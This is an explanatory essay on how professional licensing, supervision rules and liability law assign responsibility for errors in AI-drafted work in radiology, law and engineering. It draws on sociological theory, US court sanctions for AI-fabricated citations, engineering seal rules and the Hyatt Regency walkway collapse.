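# Who checks AI in medicine, law and engineering: professional control, liability and the role of managers

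## How professions gain control of work and how the law decides who answers for it

Professional oversight of AI means that a qualified person checks what an AI system produces before anyone relies on it. In medicine, law and engineering, that person usually holds a state licence. Licensing rules, professional codes and liability law together determine who must answer for mistakes the check misses. Those rules developed around human assistants, reference books and calculating tools. AI systems now draft scan reports, court briefs and structural designs, and people disagree about whether the old rules still assign responsibility correctly.

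In an invented case, a woman with a persistent cough has a chest scan at her local hospital. An AI tool drafts the report, which records no abnormality. A radiologist (a doctor who specialises in reading medical images) looks at the scan beside the draft and signs. The report misses a small tumour near the top of the left lung, which another doctor finds fourteen months later, when it is harder to treat. The hospital chose the tool and decided how many scans the radiologist should get through in a shift. In AI regulation, the software company that built the tool is called the developer and the hospital is called the deployer.

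Sociologists of the professions have mostly studied why checking the draft is a radiologist's job, and lawyers who owes the patient anything when the check fails. The answers depend on each other, because a profession that controls a kind of work also sets much of the standard that courts use to judge that work.

### How professions win work and keep it

The sociologist Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) is the most influential account of how an occupation comes to control a kind of work. Earlier writers had concentrated on professions' schools, associations, licences and codes of ethics. Abbott thought these were a poor guide to what makes an occupation a profession. He pointed out that beauticians have licences and estate agents have ethics codes, in a passage that the sociologist Mark Carrigan quotes at length in *Generative AI and the threat to the academic profession*.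 Abbott argued that abstract knowledge distinguishes a profession, and that its members can use this knowledge to redefine problems, defend their tasks against outsiders and claim new ones. He called the link between a profession and its work "jurisdiction". In practice, this is the profession's recognised claim to do a kind of work, set its standards and judge its results.

Abbott divided professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. Diagnosis sorts a client's problem into a category the profession recognises. Treatment is the action taken in response, and inference is the reasoning that connects the two when the connection is not obvious. A radiologist makes a diagnosis by deciding that a grey smudge is a growth and not a blood vessel. Inference means weighing its size, the patient's smoking history and her previous scan to judge whether she needs a biopsy, a repeat scan or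 nothing. The radiologist's treatment, if any, is the recommendation at the end of the report. These medical terms also fit other professions reasonably well. A lawyer classifies a dispute as a breach of contract, reasons about which precedents apply and files a claim. An engineer works out the loads on a beam, reasons about how it might fail and specifies the steel.

Inference does most to keep outsiders away. Abbott warned that if a given diagnosis always leads to the same treatment, people will ask why an expensive professional is needed. But if nothing becomes routine, the profession cannot cope with the volume of work. Carrigan, in *Generative AI, the threat of automation and the treatment/diagnosis link*, takes up this dilemma and adds that generative AI can work on both sides of the link between diagnosis and treatment, with one automated system classifying the problem and another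 carrying out the response. He was writing about universities, and he expected an intermediate stage in which professionals set limits for the systems and step in when something goes wrong. The radiologist in the opening case is roughly at that stage. The tool has made the diagnosis and worded the conclusion, and the radiologist's inference is reduced to deciding whether to agree. This carries some risk of deskilling, the loss of skill that can follow when a machine takes over the skilled part of a job.

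Professions compete for jurisdiction in the law, public opinion and the workplace, according to *Evolving academic library specialities* (Cox and Corrall, 2013). Who controls the work can differ greatly between the three. Formal rules separate occupations clearly, but at work people pick up each other's tasks, a process Abbott called assimilation. Abbott found signs of this gap in *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (1986), for which he collected complaints about unqualified people doing lawyers' work in England between 1870 and 1940 and in two American states between 1910 and 1950. American lawyers mainly faced competition from corporations, and English lawyers from the state. The American Bar Association negotiated formal agreements with several rival groups, including collection agencies in 1937, insurance adjusters in 1939 and accountants in 1944. Abbott gave these agreements little attention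 because he thought they had little to do with what happened in the workplace. He admitted that his counts of complaints were rough, but his observation about the agreements does not depend on them. It also applies directly to AI, since a rule that a radiologist must approve every report establishes who has the legal claim to the work but does not determine what the radiologist actually does with the two-hundredth scan of the day.

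Contests over work end, at least for a time, in what Abbott called settlements. An AI system cannot be a party to a settlement because it has no association, licence or standing to argue for anything. In the reading of scans, the parties are the radiologists and whoever owns or runs the AI tool. With the parties defined this way, each of Abbott's settlements has a counterpart in that work.

| Settlement | Between two occupations | With AI in the reading of scans |
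|---|---|---|
| Full control | One group does the work and keeps the others out | Radiologists read every scan and use software only to take measurements; at the other extreme, an AI service issues reports that no radiologist sees |
| Subordination | One group works under the direction of another | The tool drafts, and a radiologist corrects and signs |
| Division of labour | Two groups split the work | The tool reports the scans it rates as clearly normal, and radiologists read the rest |
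| Advisory role | One group comments on work that another controls | The tool points out possible misses after the radiologist has finished; or a radiologist advises a service that software runs |
| Intellectual control | A profession keeps charge of the knowledge and lets others practise | Radiologists set the tests and the acceptable error rates, and family doctors use the tool on their own |
| Division by client | Each group serves different clients | Patients at a teaching hospital get a radiologist, and patients at a remote clinic get the software |

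The first case is subordination, which professions tend to prefer because it lets them take on more work than they could do by hand while keeping control of it. Abbott's example is English solicitors, whose most valuable monopoly was conveyancing, the legal transfer of land. By the twentieth century they had handed this work to managing clerks, under what Abbott called "very loose supervision". One estimate he cites puts the number of clerks in 1939 at about 75,000, or five for every solicitor, though another source gives only 30,000 for the mid-1960s. If the ratio was anywhere near five to one, solicitors probably did not check each document carefully before it went out, but they could at least train and question their clerks.

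A recent study of newsrooms suggests how subordination can go wrong when the subordinate is a machine. In *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 media professionals in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. The journalists were willing to let AI change the form of a story but wanted to control its meaning themselves. However, they also used AI tools for research, and those tools affected which sources and viewpoints they saw. The researchers concluded that the journalists remained formally responsible for outcomes shaped by decisions they could not fully see or control. Sixteen interviews in an unlicensed occupation cannot show how common this problem is in radiology, but it is plausible there too, because a draft report that records no abnormality does not show the radiologist which possible findings the software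 discarded.

In his lecture for librarians, *Professionalism and the Future of Librarianship* (1998), Abbott worried more about organisations than machines as a threat to professional control. He had not seen machines as the main threat in 1988 either. Expertise, he wrote, can reside in people, things or organisations. Legal forms, calculating machines and engineering formulas had held expertise for generations, but they had mostly taken over routine work and could not change or reproduce themselves. Experts also often controlled them, as lawyers controlled their own citation system. A hospital corporation or a large firm can take on expert work from the simplest to the most complex. Outsiders often own it, and the cost of its staff, buildings and machines subjects it to commercial rules as much as professional ones.

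AI undermines the first half of this argument and strengthens the second. A system that drafts a complete diagnostic report is no longer limited to the simplest work, and its developer can retrain it without asking radiologists. It is also expensive to build, and it enters the hospital through a purchasing decision. So it seems best to treat AI, in Abbott's terms, as expertise built into a thing that organisations control, and to expect professionals to compete with managers more than with machines.

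### Market, management or profession

Eliot Freidson, a sociologist best known for his work on doctors, built his theory around that contest. His *Theory and the Professions* (1989) defines a profession as an occupation whose members control recruitment, training and the work itself. The alternatives are control by consumers, who buy from whomever they like, and control by a central authority such as the state or a firm's management. Full professional control requires, among other things, that only members may supervise and evaluate the work. In *Professionalism, the Third Logic* (2001), Freidson develops the three arrangements as "logics", simplified models that can be compared with real workplaces, and defends professional control as a workable alternative to consumerism and bureaucracy.

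Each logic would produce a different check on the scan report. Under the market, patients or their insurers would choose between a cheap reading by software and a more expensive one by a radiologist, and would bear the consequences of choosing badly. Under management, the hospital would decide which scans need a human reader and how many minutes to allow for each. Under professional control, radiologists would decide both, and would judge whether their colleagues had looked carefully enough. Real hospitals mix all three. In the opening case, a radiologist signs the report, working with a tool and a timetable that management provides.

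Freidson pointed out that professions have no power of their own to insist on their logic. They have to persuade the state to grant and protect that power, and they do so by claiming that lay people cannot evaluate such complex work and that members will put clients' interests before their own. He thought professions rarely, if ever, live up to the second claim. He also saw that professionals decide how to work when their clients are many, scattered and individually weak, but that clients decide when they are few and powerful. He cited a study of the Chicago bar, in which lawyers at prestigious firms serving corporations had less power over their clients than lawyers serving individuals and small businesses did. Similarly, a hospital that buys all of a radiologist's working time has a great deal of influence over the radiologist, while a single patient has little.

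Magali Sarfatti Larson took a more suspicious view of the bargain in *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977), which describes the growth of professions in England and the United States as a deliberate collective project. *Professions and organizations* (Muzio and Kirkpatrick, 2011) summarises this project as a systematic attempt to turn scarce cultural and technical resources into secure social and financial rewards. Practitioners form an association and standardise training so that the public can tell their services from those of rivals, then ask the state to guarantee the difference. The result is closure, a sheltered market in which people without the credential may not compete, so on this account licensing protects practitioners' incomes whether or not it protects the public.

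Four decades later, in *Professions Today* (2018), Larson criticized the book as too abstract and too reliant on other people's histories. It treated each profession as united from the start, when reformers had to create that unity, and it ignored the fact that the classic professions were mostly male and white. She kept the central argument that knowledge alone never secured a profession's position. Later comparative research has, if anything, strengthened that argument. Larson cites Matthew Ramsey's work on medical monopolies, which showed that a strong state could give a profession its privileges before the profession had demonstrated any technical superiority. Freidson put less weight on how much professionals earn and more on the security that comes from restricting who may do and supervise the work.

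A rule reserving the final signature on AI output for radiologists may protect patients, radiologists' incomes or both. Finding out which requires evidence of how many AI errors licensed reviewers find, compared with other people or with no reviewer, whatever the motives of the rule's defenders.

### The legal tools

Five legal tools apply when the check fails. Their details vary by country and by American state, but their outlines are similar wherever the law descends from English common law.

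**Licence and discipline.** A licence is the state's permission to do work that is unlawful without it. Legislatures commonly leave admission and discipline to a board that includes members of the profession, or to the profession's own body. Boon and Semple's *Still Special After All These Years?* describes legal professions as regulating themselves with powers that the state delegates, expressly or by implication. The usual justification is that lawyers should be independent of government. A board can reprimand, suspend or strike off a practitioner even if nobody has been harmed, but it does not normally compensate the patient. In the opening case, the board can discipline the radiologist. The hospital may need its own licence, but the manager who bought the tool often has no medical licence to lose, and neither does the developer. A regulator of medical devices can, however, refuse or withdraw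 permission to sell the tool. Discipline may also be weaker in practice than the rules suggest. Abbott remarked in 1998 that malpractice lawyers disciplined American doctors more than the doctors' own boards did.

**Negligence and the standard of care.** A patient who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and fell short of it, and that this caused her harm. Professionals are judged against the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent member of the profession would have done in the circumstances. Malpractice is a professional's failure to meet that standard that harms a client or patient. The radiologist was not negligent, even though the report was wrong, if the tumour was so faint that most competent radiologists would have missed it. An AI draft that missed the tumour is unlikely to be much of a defence if it was plain to anyone who looked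 properly, though the use of such drafts may in time change what counts as competent reading. The patient must also show that finding the tumour fourteen months earlier would probably have made a difference to her.

Courts learn what competent radiologists do mainly from other radiologists, who appear as expert witnesses. Freidson's condition that only members of a profession evaluate its work therefore partly holds in court. Judges can reject a profession's customs as careless, but they seldom do so in medical cases. The hospital may also be negligent if it bought the tool without trying it on its own patients, ignored earlier misses or set a pace at which nobody could read images carefully. The developer may be negligent if it tested the tool badly. Claims against them are harder to bring because the evidence is in purchasing files, staffing records and software logs, whereas the radiologist's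 name is on the report.

Under **vicarious liability**, an employer is legally responsible for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If the hospital employs the radiologist, the patient can claim against the hospital for the radiologist's negligence. If the radiologist belongs to an independent practice, the hospital may not be liable, although many American courts hold it liable where patients reasonably took the doctor for one of its staff. The important limit for AI is that a human must have committed the wrong, because software is not an employee. If the radiologist read the scan as carefully as a competent colleague would have, the patient has no vicarious claim against anyone for the tool's mistake.

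**Product liability.** An injured patient can bring this kind of claim against the developer. A maker or seller is responsible for harm caused by a defect in a product's manufacture, design or warnings. For some defects, above all manufacturing ones, the injured person need not prove carelessness. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, but the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 expressly includes it. One wrong report does not prove that scan-reading software is defective. If the developer stated honestly that the software misses a certain share of small tumours, and no safer design was available, the missed tumour may be one of that share. The developer can also point to its instructions, which probably told the hospital to have a qualified radiologist review every draft. The hospital is usually not subject to product liability, because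 courts tend to regard hospitals as providing a service, not selling the equipment they use.

A hospital and an AI developer can agree by contract which of them ultimately pays if a patient is harmed. The developer may cap its liability at the price of the software, disclaim any promise of accuracy, or require the hospital to cover its losses if a patient sues. It may also make human review of every output a condition of use, which allows it to argue that any error that got through was the reviewer's. These terms do not bind the patient, who never agreed to them and can still sue anyone who wronged them. In many places, the law also prevents hospitals from making patients sign away claims for negligent injury.

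Several of these legal tools can apply at once, and a court can hold more than one party liable for the same harm and divide the damages among them. There may also be cases where none applies. Suppose the patient was diagnosed late even though the radiologist read as well as most colleagues would have, the hospital chose the software sensibly and staffed the department adequately, and the software performed as its developer had promised. The patient would probably have no claim under ordinary negligence and product liability rules.

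There are four competing views on who should be responsible. One is that the professional who signs a document should answer for all of it, whoever or whatever drafted it. Another is that responsibility should follow control, so developers and deployers should answer for errors that their design, purchasing and staffing decisions made likely. A third is that AI services approved by a regulator should be allowed to do certain work without a professional reviewing each result. Finally, critics of the signature itself warn that a named reviewer who lacks the time, information or authority to reject an output can shield the institution from blame and leave the public unprotected.

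## The case for holding the professional who signs responsible, as courts hold lawyers

American courts already hold lawyers responsible for every citation in the briefs they file, whether it came from an assistant, a law book or a chatbot. In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), an opinion by Judge John Bush, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit fined two Tennessee lawyers $15,000 each for briefs containing more than two dozen fake citations and false statements of fact. According to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026), the court never expressly found that AI had produced the citations, because lawyers must read a case before citing it, however they found it.

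The best argument for this rule is that when people share a task, each may rely on another to check the work, so nobody does. This happened at a large law firm in the Northern District of Alabama case *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025). A partner asked ChatGPT for cases to support two motions and added them to the drafts without looking them up. The lawyer who had written the drafts corrected the partner's additions for grammar and filed them, since he did not usually check citations from his supervisors. The head of the practice group let his name go on both motions without verifying anything. The judge held all three responsible. Because the duty to check cannot be delegated, none of them could avoid responsibility by blaming the others.

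The rule is also easier to enforce than claims against developers or employers, because the basic breach is plain from the filing itself, while those claims depend on the defendants' internal records. In *Johnson*, the opposing side raised its suspicions on 15 May 2025. By the next day the judge had searched for each case herself and ordered the lawyers to explain, and on 19 May they admitted what had happened. But deciding on a punishment took two more months, and Bush complained in *Whiting* that his court had to verify every citation in three appeals.

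Finally, the rule puts the duty on someone who can carry it out. A lawyer has the training to read a case, access to a legal database and the power not to file. The judge in *Johnson* thought that even a spot check would have exposed the problem. Freidson's account of professions also suggests that the duty is fair. If the state protects lawyers' control of legal work because lay people cannot evaluate it, lawyers can hardly refuse to evaluate what they submit.

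### The rules behind the signature

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers most papers that lawyers file in civil cases in US federal trial courts. By signing, filing or later relying on a paper, a lawyer certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing the law. The lawyer must first make an inquiry that is reasonable in the circumstances. The test is objective, so sincere belief in a fake case is no defence if a reasonable lawyer would have looked it up. In the Northern District of California's *Hill v. Workday* (2026), Magistrate Judge Peter Kang concluded from earlier decisions that a lawyer cannot delegate this duty to other lawyers or to technology. One of those decisions, from 1986, involved a lawyer who relied on co-counsel, so the principle predates its application to AI. Rule 11 also makes a law firm jointly responsible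 for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional.

Rule 11, however, exempts motions about discovery, the stage at which each side must share evidence with the other, and both *Johnson* and *Hill* involved discovery disputes. The judge in *Johnson* thought the exemption was an accident of drafting. She also doubted that Alabama's rule on candour applied, because it forbids only *knowing* false statements and these lawyers had not known that the cases were fake. She turned to the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers, which requires bad faith or something equivalent, and found that the lawyers' indifference to the truth of their motions qualified. Kang relied on his court's local rules as well as its inherent power. The rules for enforcing the personal duty therefore have gaps, but judges have so far been willing to fill them.

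Lawyers also owe duties under state professional rules, most of which follow the American Bar Association's Model Rules. They must be competent, which includes keeping up with relevant technology, and candid with courts. Under the California version of Rule 5.1, which Kang applied, managing lawyers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has measures to keep its lawyers within the rules, and direct supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the lawyers under them comply. Managers who make no such effort breach the rule even if they know of no particular error. Managers and supervisors also become responsible for another lawyer's violation if they learn of it in time to limit the damage and do nothing. Rule 5.3 creates similar duties regarding staff who are not lawyers.

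The ABA's ethics committee applied these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), a list of cases compiled by a company that sells legal data, summarises the opinion. Lawyers should understand a tool's benefits and risks or consult someone who does. They must review its output carefully enough to avoid making false statements to a court, and managers must set policies and supervise. The committee said the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. This seems sensible, but it gives lawyers little help in deciding how much checking is enough when the output is legal reasoning rather than a citation.

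### From the signer to the supervisor

*Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, was the first high-profile case of lawyers citing decisions invented by AI, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Lawyers for a man suing an airline over an injury used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, the man's lawyers supplied what looked like copies of the decisions, also generated by ChatGPT. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and got the reply that it was. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. He found bad faith mainly because the lawyers had misled the court after the problem came to light.

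*Hill v. Workday*, a 2025 case in the Northern District of California, went further, because the judge also punished a lawyer who had not written, signed or read the filing. Anthony Hill was suing his former employer, the software company Workday, for discrimination. In July 2025 one of his lawyers, Katherine Cervantes, signed a letter to the court about a discovery dispute. The letter cited one case that did not exist and misdescribed another. Cervantes had used CoCounsel, an AI research tool sold by the legal publisher Thomson Reuters. Judge Kang admonished her in September and described the matter as fundamentally a simple failure to check citations.

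Lenden Webb owned the firm and supervised Cervantes, and his name appeared with hers in the signature block. He did not respond when Kang ordered Hill's lawyers to explain themselves. He later said he had not thought the order was directed at him because he had done none of the research or drafting. He had worked with Cervantes for seven years and trusted her. He had also read the publisher's warning about accuracy, but said a sales representative had told him there was "no way" the tool could invent cases. But a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which UNC Law Library cites, found that AI legal research tools gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time, though current versions may do better.

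Kang held that a supervising lawyer should at minimum read and understand every filing and check its citations. Lawyers who remain counsel in a case fail in their duty if they do not question a defective filing, even one they neither drafted nor signed. He credited Webb with accepting responsibility and organising training, including sending ten staff to a conference. But he noted "with some lingering concern" that Webb had described no new procedure for checking citations himself. On 28 April 2026 Kang fined Webb $1,001 and barred the firm from paying it for him. He may have chosen that amount because California lawyers must report most court sanctions of $1,000 or more to the State Bar. He also ordered Webb to take four hours of classes on supervision and AI, and to circulate the court's orders to every lawyer and paralegal at the firm.

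Penalties based mainly on a failure to supervise appear to be rare, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026). Kang's order does not bind other judges, and his minimum looks stricter than the "reasonable efforts" that Rule 5.1 requires. If a partner with twenty junior lawyers had to check every citation in every filing, there would be little point in delegating. The judge in *Johnson* was more selective and released an associate whose name was on one of the motions, because he had no supervisory role and had not reviewed it. She also released the firm, which had warned its lawyers about AI in June 2023 and required written permission to use it for research. Judges therefore seem to consider who had authority over the work as well as whose name was on it.

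In the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), a court-appointed lawyer in a criminal appeal had a staff member upload documents to CoCounsel, an AI tool, and then spent six hours adding to the draft it produced. The judges became suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". The cases in the brief were real, but three quotations were invented and the brief misstated two of the decisions. The judges said that relying on staff to supervise the AI's work fell short of the lawyer's duties, and cited Rule 5.3, which covers supervision of people who are not lawyers. Although the lawyer had practised for 40 years without discipline and admitted his mistake promptly, they removed him from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. His client had to wait while a new lawyer started the briefs again.

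The Ninth Circuit's *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026) involved a similar failure in an asylum case. Unlicensed law graduates had written the legal arguments, and the lawyers did not check the citations. One lawyer told the judges three times that nobody had used AI, then conceded that it was possible. The court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months, mainly for their lack of candour.

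### Lawyers who miss the other side's fake cases

Some judges have begun to criticise lawyers for failing to notice fake cases in their opponents' filings. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* traces the trend to *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal decided in September 2025. The court fined one side's lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations and quotations. It also refused to award legal fees to the other side, whose lawyers had apparently not noticed the fabrications until the court raised the issue. Two months later, a Minneapolis judge called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's citations, but imposed no penalty because his own citations were genuine.

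In a California dispute over custody of a dog, a lawyer's failure to check citations may have lost her client the appeal. The opposing lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. She did not notice they were fake and repeated them in a draft order, which the trial judge adopted. Both lawyers and the judge should have looked up the cases, but none of them did. The client lost and appealed, arguing that the judge had relied on cases that did not exist. The appeal court agreed that this was an error but held that he had given up the right to complain about it, because his own lawyer had put the fake cases in front of the judge.

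Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the ABA's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that punishing lawyers whose own filings are accurate would be "somewhat of a slippery slope". Rule 11 covers what lawyers present to a court, which does not include their opponents' briefs. April Dawson, a law professor who tracks these rulings, replied that representing a client properly includes reading the cases the other side relies on. Dawson seems right about good practice, but that does not make missing an opponent's fake case a breach of Rule 11. Penalties also do not determine who will notice fake cases. In a Mississippi case in June 2026, both sides had cited hallucinated cases in their filings.

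### What the rising count can show about deterrence

The fullest public record of these cases is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It lists decisions, from any country, in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. Charlotin normally leaves out mere allegations but includes a few at his discretion. The database covers people who represent themselves as well as lawyers. It listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026, compared with 160 in a French headline from July 2025 that Charlotin quotes.

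Vaquill reported that the total had reached 2,184 by 10 October 2026, with 1,492 of the cases in the United States. It counted 4 US decisions involving a lawyer in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 so far in 2026. These add up to 586, one short of its stated total of 587, and one row of the data has no date. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, credited Charlotin with identifying 239 US cases of hallucination by lawyers, which is reasonably close to the 225 that Vaquill's figures imply by the end of 2025. The yearly figures are best treated as approximate, because Vaquill searched a free-text field for the word "lawyer", which also picks up government lawyers and decisions involving several kinds of people.

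Only 116 of the 587 entries record a professional sanction, and 158 record a sum of money, with a median of $3,000, so the total is not a count of punishments.

Several judges have taken the growing number of cases as proof that mild penalties do not work. Bush justified the $15,000 fines in *Whiting* partly on the grounds that cases kept coming despite smaller fines. In a passage quoted in Yellowhammer News' *Federal judge issues scathing order against three Alabama attorneys*, the judge in *Johnson* wrote that if fines and embarrassment worked, there would be fewer cases to cite. She disqualified the lawyers instead of fining them.

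This reasoning is weaker than it looks. The number of recorded cases in a year is roughly a product of four quantities:

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with an unchecked error × share of those that someone catches × share of those that reach the database

Penalties are meant to reduce the share of AI-assisted briefs that contain an invented case, but the number of AI-assisted briefs and the proportion of invented cases that get recorded have probably been rising. Suppose that lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year, 2% contain an invented case, and one in twenty of those is recorded in the database. That makes ten recorded cases. The next year lawyers file 60,000 such briefs, 1% contain an invented case, and one in four of those is recorded, which makes 150. The count has risen fifteenfold even though the error rate has halved. These figures are hypothetical, but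 the actual count for US lawyers rose almost fifteenfold between 2024 and 2025. In 2026 it was on course to slightly more than double, but that slowdown is no better evidence that penalties are working than the earlier rise was that they were failing.

Detection has probably improved, because judges now know what to look for, opposing lawyers have been told to check, and Charlotin has built an automated reference checker. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings go unchallenged.

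The count does show that publicity and the existing penalties have not stopped the problem. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) recalled expecting in 2023 that the story of *Mata* would keep many lawyers from making the same mistake, and called that expectation naive. Warnings can also fail in individual cases, as when the partner in *Johnson* broke a firm policy he knew about. Eight months after that decision, another judge in the same court, the Northern District of Alabama, was dealing with more invented citations in *State National v. Dimon Treadwell* (2026). But such examples cannot show how many lawyers were deterred, because those lawyers do not appear in any database.

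A better test would be to check a random sample of filings each year, using the same method, and to compare courts that impose heavy penalties with courts that do not. Without such a test, it is hard to know whether harsher punishment does more good than harm. EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach?*, a commentary on *Johnson*, questions whether severe public sanctions that could alter a lawyer's career are the right response.

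### Citations and harder judgments

The rule may work well for citations, but citations are unusually easy to check. Finding out whether a case exists takes seconds in a legal database. Confirming a quotation means opening the case and searching for the words, and lawyers who check only that the case exists will miss many errors. In *Noland*, 21 of the 23 quotations from cases in the opening brief were fabricated, although most of the cited cases were real. Checking what a case decided takes longer still. The brief in *Farris* said that the judges in an earlier case had reversed a sentencing increase, and someone had to read that decision to discover that they had upheld it.

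Checking citations does not show what a brief has left out. If an AI tool drafts a brief in which every citation is accurate but the client's best defence is missing, the lawyer would have to research the problem independently to notice, which is much of the work the tool was supposed to save. The opposing lawyer has no reason to point out the omission, and the judge may never see it. The judge in *Johnson* recognised a related limit when she distinguished invented citations from legal views that are open to reasonable debate. Courts punish lawyers for invented citations, but a client harmed by a lawyer's poor judgment usually has to sue for malpractice.

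An analysis published by Social Science Space found that fabricated citations were the most common type of incident recorded up to December 2025. They may well be the most common AI error in legal work, but they are also the easiest to catch, and a database of court decisions cannot show which of these explains the finding.

Two other features of the legal example may not carry over to medicine. First, court cases have an opposing side with a reason to look for mistakes, and a judge who reads both briefs. A radiologist who signs an AI-drafted report on a chest scan has no opponent checking it and no database that lists the tumours in the image. To verify that the scan shows no abnormality, the radiologist has to read it again, which may take about as long as reading it without the draft. Second, because most US states bar non-lawyers from owning law firms, the manager in *Hill* was a lawyer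 whom the court could discipline, while a hospital manager may hold no licence.

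## How far the same rule reaches in engineering

Licensed engineers work under a stricter rule than lawyers in one respect. A lawyer may sign a brief that someone else wrote entirely, after checking it properly, but an engineer who approves a bridge design must also have directed the work while it was under way. Engineers mark their approval with a seal, a stamp that carries their name and licence number, and cities generally refuse permits for large buildings if the structural drawings lack one. However, most American engineers never need a seal, including nearly everyone who writes software or builds AI systems.

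### What an engineer must do before sealing

Each state has its own engineering law, but the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), an association of the state licensing boards, publishes model texts for states to adopt. NCEES's *Model Law* (2023) defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision" of engineering work. Under NCEES's *Model Rules* (2022), an engineer has responsible charge of a document only if four conditions hold and the engineer has documented them:

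1. The client asked the engineer, or someone at the engineer's firm, for the work.
2. The engineer supervised the preparation of the document and contributed to it before it was finished.
3. The engineer reviewed the final version.
4. The engineer had the authority to make any necessary changes, and made them.

The second condition is the hardest to apply to AI. An engineer who uses an AI tool to design a footbridge is probably supervising the work if they set the loads, choose the type of structure, reject two early layouts and then check the result. Typing one sentence and receiving a complete set of drawings probably does not count as supervision, however carefully the engineer reads them afterwards. Many real cases will fall in between, and the model text does not settle them.

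The Model Rules also cover engineers who take over a design from someone else, for instance when the first engineer is unavailable or a client wants to adapt a standard plan to a new site. The new engineer must perform all the professional work, including the calculations and the research into building codes, and may keep only non-professional work such as drafting. If a board applied this provision, which NCEES did not write for AI, to a finished design from an AI tool, the engineer would save little more than the drafting time.

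The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a membership organisation, is more explicit. Its definition of responsible charge requires the engineer to take an active part "from conception to completion", and rules out simply reviewing drawings afterwards without being involved in the design. NSPE's ethics board applied this definition to AI in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, which NSPE announced in the September 2025 issue of its newsletter, *PE Matters*.

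In this case, a client hired an environmental engineer to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and to design changes to groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The mentor who used to review the engineer's drafts had retired. The engineer used AI software to draft the report, then checked the key facts against journal articles and searched online to make sure the wording was not copied. For the plans, the engineer used an unfamiliar AI drafting tool and gave the result only a cursory review. The client found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and left out safety features that local regulations required.

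The ethics board found the use of AI for the report partly ethical. The engineer was competent and had checked the text thoroughly, but had put the client's private information into the software without permission and had left out technical citations. The board found that using AI for the plans was not wrong in itself, but that the engineer had failed to keep responsible charge over the tool and its output before sealing the plans. It concluded that the engineer had no duty to tell the client about the use of AI unless the contract required it. This is hard to reconcile with the board's own discussion, where it said that AI had shaped both documents enough to warrant disclosure under the society's rule on giving credit.

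The board's approval of how the engineer checked the report is also hard to reconcile with the society's definition, because most of the checking came after the AI had written the draft. The engineer had at least supplied the information, refined the draft with further prompts and observed the site for over a year. That may be enough involvement, but the board does not explain how much an engineer needs. It does compare the AI tool to an engineering intern, and says the engineer should give it guidelines and constraints, then challenge and understand its recommendations before accepting them.

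NSPE's opinions do not bind the state boards, which decide whether an engineer keeps a licence. The boards seem to have relied mostly on their existing rules. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI like any other software tool and concludes that Texas needs no new policy for it. Under the opinion, engineers remain responsible for whatever they seal. They should check that AI output is complete and accurate, avoid using AI for projects in which they lack competence, and protect their clients' data. The opinion emphasises reviewing the output and gives no advice on directing the tool beforehand.

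NCEES went somewhat further in August 2025 with a new position statement in its *Manual of Policy and Position Statements* (2025). The statement tells engineers to independently check AI output before using it, and calls for documentation of the methods, data sources and assumptions behind the results. It also asks the state boards to write specific rules or guidelines. In North Carolina, an engineer must direct the work throughout its development, according to *Ethics Program* (2026), a set of training slides. Until May 2024, engineers there could have responsible charge only over employees, according to NC Construction News' *Law*. The old rule therefore assumed that drafts came from the engineer's own staff.

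### The Hyatt Regency walkways

The leading American precedent on the seal involves a change that the engineers did not draw. On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways, one directly below the other, fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, and killed 114 people. In the original design, long steel rods ran from the ceiling through the beams of the fourth-floor walkway to the second-floor walkway. Each walkway rested on its own nuts on the rods, so the fourth-floor connection had to support only that walkway.

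The company that made the steel parts found this arrangement impractical and replaced each long rod with two shorter ones. The first hung the upper walkway from the ceiling, and the second hung the lower walkway from the upper one. If each walkway put a load of *P* on a connection, the connection at the upper, fourth-floor walkway now had to carry 2*P*.

The steel company showed the change in its shop drawings, the detailed plans a factory works from. It sent a package of 42 drawings to the structural engineers in February 1979, and they returned it ten days later with their firm's review stamp. Nobody had calculated whether the new connection would hold. The National Bureau of Standards, a federal agency that investigated the collapse, found that even the original connection would have had only about 60% of the strength the city's building code required.

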